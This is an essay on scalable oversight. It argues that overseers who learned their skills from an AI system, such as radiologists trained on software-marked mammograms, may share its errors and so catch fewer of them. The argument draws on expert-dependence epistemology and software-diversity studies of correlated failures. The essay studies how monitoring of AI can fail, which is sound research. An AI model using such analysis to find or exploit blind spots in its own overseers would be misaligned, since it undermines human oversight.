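# Overseers who learn their expertise from the AI systems they oversee

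## People who learn from the AI systems they check

Some of the people who check the work of AI systems learned part of their trade from those same systems. In breast screening, for example, many programmes have two readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and software can now do one of the two readings. Suppose a radiologist trained on a library of old mammograms on which the software had marked the suspicious spots, and she now works as second reader behind that software. When a mammogram reaches her with no marks on it, she has to decide whether the software has missed a tumour. Her training made her a better reader, which helps with most images. But if the software misses one kind of tumour, it also left that kind unmarked in her training library, and she may have learned to miss it too.

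An overseer judges whether an AI system's output or conduct is right, and the verdict has consequences. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists this job in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Each received mammograms marked by a first reader, either software or human, and could accept marks, dismiss them or add new ones. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of the readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of those.

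Checking an AI system gets harder as the system gets better. A weak system makes mistakes that any competent person can see. Once the system outperforms the person checking it, most of its remaining mistakes look right to her, and much of what looks wrong to her is right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, usually with help from AI. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training, and that Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes both concerns, saying that supervision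 becomes difficult when an AI agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Adding reviewers would help with speed but would not help much with expertise if none of them has it.

Most proposed methods are meant to make judging easier. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Other methods split a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to assess. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. A different approach is to help the overseer learn more. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues treat the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap between system and overseer, and an overseer who learns more narrows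 that gap.

If an overseer needs to know things that the best human experts do not know, no human expert can teach her, and the system is the one place where that knowledge is likely to exist. Hospitals are also short of staff with time to teach, which is why *Radiology AI training and assessment* suggests that AI could teach trainees how to report on images. AI may be a reasonable substitute for a human teacher. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, describe a trial with twelve residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with diagnostic software scored 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 54 for those with an expert teacher and 38 for those who studied alone. Twelve people are too few to show that software and an expert teach equally well, but both groups scored far higher than the residents who studied alone.

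### What stays when the system is off

An AI system can change a person's judgement in several ways, which the literature often doesn't distinguish. Absorbed expertise is skill or concepts that a person learned from the system and still uses when it is switched off. Live assistance is advice from the system that she sees while making a judgement. Deskilling, as medical writers call it, is the loss of abilities that she already had but stopped using because the system did the work.

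To tell whether people have learned from an AI system or are only helped while it runs, researchers have to test them without it both before and after they have worked with it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 Norwegian doctors who search the bowel for polyps. The inexperienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it running, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, the last figure was no better than the first. The software helped these doctors while it ran, with no clear sign that they gained or lost skill. By contrast, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) compared radiology residents scoring images with and without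 AI support. They made fewer errors with the support, which again shows live assistance, although the title suggests a change in skill.

People also do not automatically absorb what an AI system shows them. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), students spent an hour with X-rays on which software had coloured in the decay. A day later, without the software, they scored no higher than classmates who had had an ordinary lesson. But an hour is much less than the months or years the radiologist in the example has had.

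Her problem also differs from automation bias, the better-known worry about people who work with machines. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough verification, or to neglect evidence against them. A person may miss a problem because no alert appeared (omission), or let the system's wrong advice replace her own correct judgement (commission). In its plainest form, automation bias is deference, where she accepts an answer because it came from the system, without assessing the case.

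Automation bias occurs only when a person can see what the system flagged, or that it flagged nothing, so a clinic can try to reduce it by hiding the software's marks until the radiologist has written down her own reading, or by reminding her where the marks came from. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of all cases when they knew whether software or a colleague had done the first reading, and in 13.6% when they did not. Knowing the source may make people look harder. It will help much less when a radiologist has learned to make the same mistake as the software, because she can assess the case carefully, with every mark hidden, and still see nothing wrong.

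### AlphaZero and KataGo

Chess and Go provide some of the clearest evidence on learning from machines. The best programs play far better than any human, and the result of a game is an outside standard, a test of who is right that doesn't depend on the judgement of the program or of people who learned from it.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. Its method is self-play, in which a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the outcome. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search procedure then tries out continuations, concentrating on those the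 network rates highly, and returns improved move probabilities **π**. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules fix the outcome *z* as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate towards the real result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third only keeps the parameters small. After four hours of this training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program that relied on features handcrafted by human experts. The finished version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

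No human player contributes to this loop, but it can still leave mistakes uncorrected. Training corrects a wrong estimate when games turn out differently from what the network predicted. If the program's own games seldom reach a certain kind of position, or if neither side finds the move that would punish an error there, the error can survive.

KataGo applies much the same method to Go. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained it from random play with no human games, but gave it somewhat more help than AlphaZero got, through some Go-specific inputs and extra training targets such as which player ends up owning each point of the board. It overtook a strong earlier program in only 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu also put the code and the superhuman trained networks online, so anyone with a suitable computer can study with it. *Adversarial Policies Beat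 Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, found by attacking it with opponents built to defeat it.

### What humans know and what machines know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. Each circle covers concepts and knowledge, and the abilities that come with them. The overlap, M∩H, is what humans and machines share, while M−H is unique to machines and H−M is unique to humans. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

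The overlap between human and machine concepts can be large even when the machine learned without human examples. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to reconstruct familiar chess concepts, such as whether a player could capture the opposing queen, from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. They succeeded at least in part for many of them, although AlphaZero had not trained on any human games.

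*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares software and radiologists on mammograms from 454 cases in which a survivor had developed cancer in the other breast. It reports how many cancers were found by both, by only the software, by only the radiologists, and by neither.

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 205 | 66 |
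| Software missed it | 38 | 145 |

The 66 correspond to M−H and the 38 to H−M. Ultrasound, other scans or a physical examination found the 145 that both had missed. That last number could be large even if neither had learned from the other, since some tumours hardly show on a mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar pattern among 18 cancers that came to light after a negative screening, of which the software had correctly located three.

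When people learn from a machine, some of what only the machine knew (M−H) moves into the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted this, and the four grandmasters they worked with solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. For oversight, however, what only people know (H−M) matters most, because this is where a person can correct the machine. Learning from the machine might leave H−M unchanged, or might shrink it, for instance if a player drops a sound old rule of thumb because the program doesn't follow it, or stops practising the kind of position in which the rule was useful.

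The diagram also has no place for mistakes, since everything in either circle counts as knowledge. A program like KataGo also has false beliefs, in the thin sense that it reliably misjudges certain positions. A pupil picks up both knowledge and false beliefs from the program's recommended moves, and a recommendation that surprises her could be another move 37 or a blunder. If she adopts the blunder, she and the program have a shared blind spot, a kind of case that both get wrong in the same way. Schut and colleagues marked the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's solutions, so a grandmaster who repeated a mistake in those solutions would have been marked correct.

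### The argument in four premises

The worry about the radiologist comes down to this:

1. An overseer is useful for catching the system's errors.
2. What an overseer catches depends on where her own errors fall, and not only on how many she makes.
3. People who learn from a system take over some of its errors.
4. The skill they gain does not make up for this.

Each of the four could be false, but if they all hold, an overseer who has learned from a system is a worse check on it than she would have been without its teaching.

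Overseers do more than catch errors, so Premise 1 is not a definition, although it sounds like one. They also carry responsibility and decide what the system should do. If most of an overseer's value comes from this other work, it matters less that she catches fewer errors. It also matters less wherever something else would expose the errors in time.

Premise 2 would be weaker if accuracy alone were enough to predict an overseer's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she recognises as errors. The breast cancer figures make that hard to believe. If those radiologists had learned to see exactly what the software saw, they would have found 271 cancers instead of 243, but none of the 183 that the software missed. A more serious objection is that people can sometimes spot an error without being able to do the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025)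 draws on this possibility, since a specialist who cannot give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. If overseers catch most errors this way, their own mistakes on the task are less useful for predicting what they will miss.

Medicine has a term for premise 3, mis-skilling, which Greengrass uses for erroneous or biased output that becomes part of a clinician's later reasoning, but the term is not evidence that this happens. The right test would compare people who learned from a system with equally skilled people who learned elsewhere, with the system switched off, on cases that the system gets wrong by an outside standard. If the people who learned from the system did no worse, that would cast serious doubt on the premise. The premise could also fail because people, like the dental students, absorb too little from the system to pick up its errors.

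Premise 4 is about quantities, so it may well hold for some people and not others. A beginner has little in H−M to lose and catches few errors, so almost any competent teaching could raise her catch rate, whereas an expert has more to lose. A catch rate that rises after people learn from the system they check would count against the premise, but higher test scores would not be enough. The trial of twelve residents measured scores and agreement with senior radiologists, which don't show how often those residents would notice a mistake by the software that taught them.

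## What it means for an overseer to be independent

It is natural to worry that the radiologist is no longer independent of the software, but people mean several things by "independent", and premises 2 and 3 rely on different meanings. Premise 2 is about which cases an overseer gets wrong. Premise 3 infers something about her errors from where she learned her trade, so it holds only if where she learned affects the errors she makes.

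### Errors, source and interest

An overseer has independence of errors if she is no more likely to make a mistake where the system makes one than where it doesn't. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defines this precisely. Two people's beliefs about a claim are completely independent if, when the claim is true, learning what one of them believes does not change the chance that the other believes it, and the same holds when the claim is false. When reading mammograms of women who have breast cancer, the radiologist should be no more likely to miss the cancer where the software missed it than where the software found it. Among healthy women, she should be no more likely to raise a false alarm where the software raised one.

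The definition treats true and false claims separately because two good judges often agree simply by both being right. Barnett points out that if two people each answer five in six questions correctly, they must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have never met. High agreement between an overseer and a system is therefore no sign that she relies on it.

Hardly any overseer would fully meet this standard, since some tumours are hard for anyone to see. The important measure in practice is error overlap, which is how much more often the overseer errs on cases the system gets wrong than on cases in general.

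An overseer has independence of source if her belief didn't come from the system. She can lack it in two ways. In deference, her verdict on an image comes from the software's verdict on that image. In absorbed expertise, she reaches the verdict alone but uses a way of looking at images that she learned from the software.

A radiologist who checks an AI system's results has independence of interest if neither the system nor its maker can reward or penalise her for her verdict. If the company that sells the software also pays her, and drops radiologists who dispute too many of its results, she may see a tumour that the software missed and not report it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses interests separately from whether one expert copied another, and notes that interests can distort even an honest opinion. His example is an expert witness whom the defence regularly hires in a certain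 type of lawsuit. Rules against conflicts of interest can help with this problem, but they don't help when a radiologist has no stake in the software but learned her expertise from it.

A person can easily be independent in one of these ways but not in another. A radiologist who learned from human teachers but is now paid by the software company has independence of source but not of interest. A public employee who learned from the software has independence of interest but not of source.

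Barnett gives an example of independence of source without independence of errors. Imagine that people can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements or from its strut, that each method is right 90% of the time, and that nobody ever misapplies either one. One person uses head movements and judges a passing chicken to be female. Millions of others use the strut and judge it to be male. Each of the millions may have discovered the strut method alone, but they all get the same chickens wrong, so an outsider should give their joint opinion no more weight than the opinion of any one of them.

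Even a radiologist who has never seen the software may miss what it misses, if she happens to look for the same signs. A test of premise 3 therefore needs to compare overseers who learned from the AI with equally skilled people who learned elsewhere.

### Goldman's condition

Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree, and argues that siding with the majority isn't always justified. His example is a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is reliable then so are the followers, since they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing them.

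A hospital is in much the same position as the novice when the software passes a mammogram as clear and the radiologist agrees. How much more confident should the hospital be, now that she has agreed? Write H for the claim that the woman has no cancer, X(H) for the software's passing the image, and Y(H) for the radiologist's passing it. Goldman measures the weight of evidence by how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false. For the software alone, this is

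P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | ¬H)

where the vertical bar means "given" and ¬H means that H is false. For the software and the radiologist together, the rules of probability let us write the corresponding ratio as a product:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | ¬H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & ¬H)]

The left-hand bracket is what the hospital had already. The right-hand bracket is everything the radiologist adds, and it is greater than 1 only if

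P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) & ¬H)

When the software has passed an image, an overseer's agreement adds evidence that there is no cancer only if she is more likely to pass the image when there is no cancer than when there is. A blind follower passes it with probability 1 in both cases, so her agreement adds nothing. The same is true of an overseer who agrees with the software in only 80% of cases, or 40%, if that rate is the same whether the software is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

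In an invented example, the software has passed 1,010 mammograms as healthy, but 10 of the women have cancer. One radiologist reviews these images and passes 900 of the 1,000 healthy ones and 6 of the 10 cancers. Among the images she passes, one woman in 151 has cancer, compared with one in 101 before her review. A second radiologist also passes 900 of the healthy images, but she passes 9 of the 10 cancers. She has overruled the software 101 times, so she could look very independent, but the cancer rate among the images she passes is still one in 101.

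Barnett illustrates this with a student who rolls a die before each exam question. On a six he writes down the opposite of his neighbour's answer, and otherwise he copies it. He is usually right and he often disagrees with her, but anyone who has already seen her answers learns nothing from his. We learn little from how often an overseer overrules the system unless we also know how often the overseer was right to do so.

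The quantity P(Y(H) | X(H) & ¬H), which also appeared in the last section under another name, is the share of the software's missed cancers that the radiologist misses too. Subtracting it from 1 gives her catch rate for missed cancers. Goldman's condition therefore says that she has to dispute a larger share of the software's wrong results than of its right ones.

This test is easy to pass. The first radiologist caught 4 of the 10 cancers that the software had missed. If she finds 9 out of 10 cancers in general, she passes easily, even though she is much more likely to miss a cancer that the software has also missed. Goldman calls this condition partial independence, and says it is enough to give her agreement some value. An overseer can meet it and still catch far fewer of the AI's errors than her general accuracy would suggest.

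Goldman describes two ways a second person could satisfy this condition. She might reach the belief without relying on the first person at all, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or she might rely on him partly but critically, listening to his reasons, thinking of possible objections he never considered, and agreeing only after she finds that the objections fail. An overseer whose whole way of judging comes from the system cannot use the first way, so she has to be able to think of objections that played no part in what the system taught her.

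### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that a second opinion can count as evidence even when it depends wholly on the first, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the dispute, identify the assumption as being that agreement from the person giving the second opinion does not change the probability of the claim. Coady objects that this person may be a good judge of whom to believe. People who repeat a weather forecast may know nothing about the weather, but if they know the forecaster's record, their repeating this forecast rather than another is a reason to trust it.

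Coady calls this skill meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this reply persuasive and gives climate science as the example. Even if most climate scientists had accepted human-made warming on the word of a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent, so their agreement would still give a layperson a strong reason to accept it.

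I think Coady is right about this as far as it goes, but it helps less with oversight than with choosing experts.

If a panel of senior radiologists approves a piece of software, a hospital has a good reason to buy it, but the approval doesn't show which of tomorrow's images the software will get wrong. Barnett distinguishes evidence that a source is reliable from evidence about a particular answer. In Barnett's example, a student named Chad copies from his classmate Beth after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His opinion of Beth is evidence for her answers, but once we know his opinion, seeing him copy a particular answer gives us no further reason to believe it. We would have just as much reason to trust her if he fell ill and missed the exam.

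Meta-expertise helps an overseer catch errors if it is detailed enough. Suppose the radiologist reads a certain type of image no better than the software, but she knows that the software does badly on that type and sends all such images for an ultrasound. She now disputes its wrong results more often than its right ones, which is all Goldman's condition requires. She probably learned about the software's weak spots from another source, such as a record of later diagnoses, rather than from the software.

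Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in 2013, which Barnett sets out at length. She distinguishes non-autonomous dependence, in which a person parrots whatever the source says, from autonomous dependence, in which a person assesses how reliable the source is, watches for evidence against the claim, and compares it with what she already believes. Alves and Posselt illustrate autonomous dependence with a food analyst who was absent when a colleague tested a pizza for gluten. She accepts the result because she trusts the colleague and because it fits with what she knows about food analysis. Her belief rests entirely on the colleague's word, but she would have rejected an absurd result, so on Lackey's view her agreement still counts for something. Lackey thinks agreement from someone who parrots the source counts for nothing because that person is irrational, so she sees no need for a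 special rule about dependence.

Barnett replies that checking matters only if it could have led to a different answer. If Chad double-checks every answer he copies but never changes one, his agreement is no evidence that the answers are right, however conscientious he feels. If he has an even chance of spotting a mistake, his agreement is useful evidence. For example, if Beth is right five times in six and Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the chance that she is right from 83% to 91%.

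Lackey's account is weak for an overseer who learned from the system because it relies on comparing results with what she already believes. The food analyst can filter out a bad result because she learned food analysis somewhere else. The radiologist learned what a tumour looks like from the software's marked images, so she can do everything Lackey asks, carefully and in good faith, and still find that a wrong result fits what she believes.

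### A textbook, two thermometers and a rule about digits

A student learns algebra from a single textbook. In chapter nine, she works through an example and gets a different answer from the one printed. She checks her work, finds no error, and concludes that the book is mistaken. She has no independence of source, because everything she used to catch the error came from the book. She can still catch it because the book is mostly right and the printed answer conflicts with the methods in earlier chapters. If the book had instead defined a term wrongly in chapter one and used it consistently afterwards, she would have had no conflict to notice. A pupil can catch her teacher's slips by comparing them with the rest of what the teacher taught, but she can't catch a mistake that runs through all of it this way.

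Suppose a technician sets a new thermometer by adjusting it until it agrees with an old one that reads two degrees too high. The new one will then read two degrees too high as well, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Nobody was gullible, and thermometers have no opinions to defer to, so shared errors don't require an uncritical mind. But if the technician matched the thermometers only at room temperature, they may disagree in an oven, and that disagreement would show that at least one is wrong. To find the error at room temperature, he needs an outside standard, such as melting ice.

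An example from arithmetic shows the difference between learning by trust and learning by understanding. A teacher correctly tells his class that a whole number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. He then wrongly tells them that the same rule works for 27. One pupil accepts both rules on trust. Asked whether 1,899 is divisible by 27, she adds the digits, gets 27, and repeats her teacher's error by answering yes, although the division leaves a remainder of 9.

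Another pupil understands why the rule for 9 works. Dividing 10 by 9 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 100 or 1,000. The number 1,899 is one thousand, eight hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, so it leaves the same remainder as 1 + 8 + 9 + 9 when divided by 9. When the teacher extends the rule to 27, this pupil can try the proof again. Dividing 10 by 27 leaves a remainder of 10, not 1, so the proof fails at the first step and she has good reason to doubt the new rule. She can catch the teacher's mistake by using a proof he taught her.

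The trusting pupil could also have caught the mistake by dividing 1,899 by 27. An easy outside check makes up for a lot of missing understanding. But she had no particular reason to do the division, and overseers mostly work where no outside check is easy. A hospital, for example, can't do a biopsy on every woman whose mammogram looks normal.

### Whether understanding restores independence

The example of the pupil with the proof suggests that understanding could make an overseer independent. Philosophers often distinguish understanding from knowledge in a way that supports this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Aristotle the view that understanding a thing means grasping its cause or explanation, not merely knowing that it is so. Linda Zagzebski, whom Malfatti quotes, holds that one person cannot give understanding to another. A good teacher can at most recreate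 the conditions that produce it, and the pupil has to do the rest. If so, an overseer who understands has done some of the thinking herself and might notice where it goes wrong.

There is also a formal version of the idea, which *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains with a pavement that may be slippery because a sprinkler has been on. Knowing that it is night tells us something about whether the pavement is slippery, but only because it tells us something about the sprinkler. Once we know whether the sprinkler has been on, the time of day is irrelevant:

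P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The sprinkler "screens off" the night, which means that once we know whether the sprinkler was on, knowing whether it was night adds no further evidence. Similarly, a teacher's reputation is a reason to believe a claim because good teachers tend to have good arguments, but a pupil who has the whole argument and can judge it has little further use for the reputation.

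When an overseer judges an argument herself, the AI she oversees still influences her verdict if it taught her what a good argument looks like. Even without that influence, people miss errors in arguments they have gone through. A proof is transferable if a typical expert can become convinced by it using only the proof and what she already knows. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* recounts other philosophers' observation that some proofs mathematicians accept contain nontrivial mistakes. Those mathematicians had the proofs in front of them and the training to follow them.

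Understanding also relies on assumptions. The second pupil understood the rule for 9, but she took ordinary arithmetic for granted. An overseer who follows a system's reasoning perfectly from a false premise will reach the same false conclusion, and reasoning more carefully only makes this more certain. To catch the error, she has to question the premise, but if she learned it from the system, she may not realize that it is a premise.

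Shared examples are harder to escape because they don't look like premises. The radiologist may understand why an irregular edge suggests cancer and be able to explain every mark in her training library. But she learned what healthy tissue looks like from the unmarked parts of those images, including any tumours the software missed. Her explanations would all be correct, but she would have learned to see tumours like those as healthy tissue that needs no explanation.

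An overseer can also miss an objection because she never thinks of it. Goldman's critical listener considers objections that the speaker did not, and a pupil who has only met the system's lines of thought may not have any. A chess player can understand every move a program recommends, and why each is better than the alternatives it shows her, and still never consider a reply it didn't show. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a similar point about groups of human experts. Ten identical experts who decide separately have in effect checked the same evidence ten times, and people who trained in the same skills, at the same institution and under the same teachers will probably offer similar perspectives even if each insists on deciding for herself.

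This also limits a remedy that works well against deference. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén describes a doctor who sets aside her colleague's diagnosis to give a second opinion. She may privately believe that the colleague is right, but she bases the second opinion only on the symptoms and test results. Dellsén distinguishes direct influence, which is taking someone's word, from indirect influence, which is hearing someone's evidence and arguments and evaluating them oneself. The doctor can exclude her colleague's direct influence because she knows what the diagnosis was and can decide not to use it. The radiologist can set aside the software's verdict on an image in the same way, but not her ability to recognise tumours, because she needs it to read the image.

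### From dependence to shared errors

Dellsén offers a proof that dependence makes agreement less reliable. He argues that, other things being equal, a claim is more likely to be true when a group of more autonomous experts agree on it than when a group of less autonomous experts do. He treats autonomy as probabilistic independence and assumes that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim.

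Wright shows that Dellsén's conclusion depends entirely on this assumption. Experts who depend on each other agree more often. If they don't agree more often on truths, all of their extra agreement must be on falsehoods, so they come out as less reliable. Suppose the autonomous group agrees on 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and the dependent group agrees on 60. On Dellsén's assumption, the dependent group also agrees on 45 truths, so it is right 75% of the time, against 90% for the autonomous group. But there is no mathematical reason to prefer this assumption to the assumption that the two groups agree on equally many falsehoods. In that case, 55 of the dependent group's 60 claims are true, or 92%, and it is the more reliable group.

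Wright also describes how dependence could help. Two experts who talk to each other may rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone, so they agree on the truth more often than they would have in isolation. Wright still thinks it is valuable for experts to decide for themselves, but for a different reason: a group that can raise a wider range of objections is less likely to accept something false. This is a claim about how people reason, and it could be wrong in a particular case.

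Learning from an AI system could make an overseer better or worse at catching its mistakes. The system may give her new objections to raise, some of which apply to its own mistakes, as the proof did for the pupil. Or its way of seeing may keep her from raising objections she otherwise would have. The student with the textbook and the technician's new thermometer both depend entirely on their source, yet the student catches an error and the thermometer repeats one. Depending on a source does not entail sharing its errors, so premise 3 needs evidence about what people who learn from AI systems adopt from them.

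## Why a more accurate overseer can catch fewer errors

Premise 2 relies on arithmetic that engineers worked out in the 1980s while trying to make software safer. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions on every input, and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs in the system that moves the slats and flaps on its A310. But the calculation only works if the failures are unrelated, and the same condition applies when a person checks an AI system.

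### How often both are wrong

Two judges can err together simply because some cases are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) illustrates this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were unrelated, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but when the first lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to hold, so the second is more likely to land tails too.

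For a system and its overseer, let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the system errs on case *x*, and *o*(*x*) the chance that the overseer does. If they judge the case separately, the chance that both err on it is *s*(*x*) · *o*(*x*). Write *s̄* and *ō* for the averages over all cases, which are simply the two error rates. The covariance of *s* and *o* is the average of

(*s*(*x*) − *s̄*) · (*o*(*x*) − *ō*)

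It is positive if the overseer tends to do worse than usual on the cases where the system does worse than usual. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging leaves the average of *s*(*x*) · *o*(*x*), minus *s̄* · *ō*. Rearranging gives

P(both err) = *s̄* · *ō* + Cov(*s*, *o*)

The first term depends only on how accurate each of them is, while the second depends on whether they err on the same cases. An overseer who learns from the system may lower *ō* and still err together with the system more often than before, if the covariance rises enough.

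Eckhardt and Lee studied programs written by programmers from a single pool, so the two functions were the same. The covariance then becomes the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. The covariance can then be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

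The covariance can be much larger than the first term. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which an average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on about 0.0034% of inputs. In the example they fail together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often, because all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. The paper also points out that two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can make a safer pair than the two best methods, which is a reason to consider pairing a taught overseer with an untaught one.

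In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of these inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

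Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary human ones. The programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to criticism of the experiment by some advocates of multi-version software.

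AI coding agents have since produced a similar result on the same task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A second judge who shares some of the first one's errors is less useful than an unrelated judge, but may still be worth having.

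The formula also works when one of the judges is a person. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies it to a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The formula assumes that the two judge each case separately. A radiologist who learned from the software but reads an image without its marks can satisfy this assumption, because whatever she learned is already part of *o*(*x*). If she sees the marks first, her chance of a mistake may depend on what the software marked. Strigini and colleagues therefore use two probabilities of a miss for each kind of case, one for when the software finds the cancer and one for when it does not. They expect both to change as radiologists get used to the software, since people may become more complacent about its marks or better at noticing its failures.

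### One overseer, before and after

Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 500 wrong. An overseer answers each question herself and flags any system answer that differs from hers. With only two possible answers, she and the system agree whenever both are wrong, so she doesn't flag those errors.

Before the overseer learns anything from the system, she is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the system's. She therefore misjudges 100 of the 500 cases that the system gets wrong. After learning from the system, she is right 95% of the time, but 300 of her 500 remaining errors are on cases that the system also gets wrong.

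| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her errors in total | 2,000 | 500 |
| System errors she misses | 100 | 300 |
| System errors she catches | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 200 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 17% | 50% |

The overseer now makes a quarter as many mistakes as before, but she catches 40% of the system's mistakes, down from 80%.

To see when this happens in general, let *L* measure error overlap:

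*L* = P(overseer errs | system errs) / P(overseer errs)

An *L* of 1 means her errors are unrelated to the system's. In terms of the earlier formula, *L* is 1 + Cov(*s*, *o*) / (*s̄* · *ō*). By definition, she misses a share *L* · *ō* of the system's errors, so her catch rate is 1 − *L* · *ō*. Learning improves her catch rate only if her error rate shrinks by a larger factor than *L* grows.

In the example, her error rate falls by a factor of four, from 20% to 5%, so she would miss as many of the system's errors as before if *L* rose from 1 to 4. In that case, 100 of her 500 remaining errors would be on cases that the system gets wrong. But *L* rises to 12, because she now errs on 60% of the cases that the system gets wrong and on 5% of cases overall. Since 12 is three times 4, she misses three times as many of the system's errors as before.

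Under this rule, an overseer can take over some of the system's errors and still become a better check on it. If *L* had risen only to 3, she would be three times as likely to err where the system errs as she is in general, and her catch rate would have risen to 85%. The more her accuracy improves, the more *L* can rise before her catch rate falls. An overseer who improves from 90% to 95% accuracy only halves her error rate, so her catch rate falls if *L* more than doubles.

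A real overseer's *L* is unlikely to start at 1. In the earlier comparison of software and radiologists on 454 cancers in breast cancer survivors, the radiologists missed 46% of all the cancers but 79% of those the software missed, which makes *L* about 1.7. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 85 missed cancers in common, but they had 145. The whole excess could be due to some cancers being hard for both to detect.

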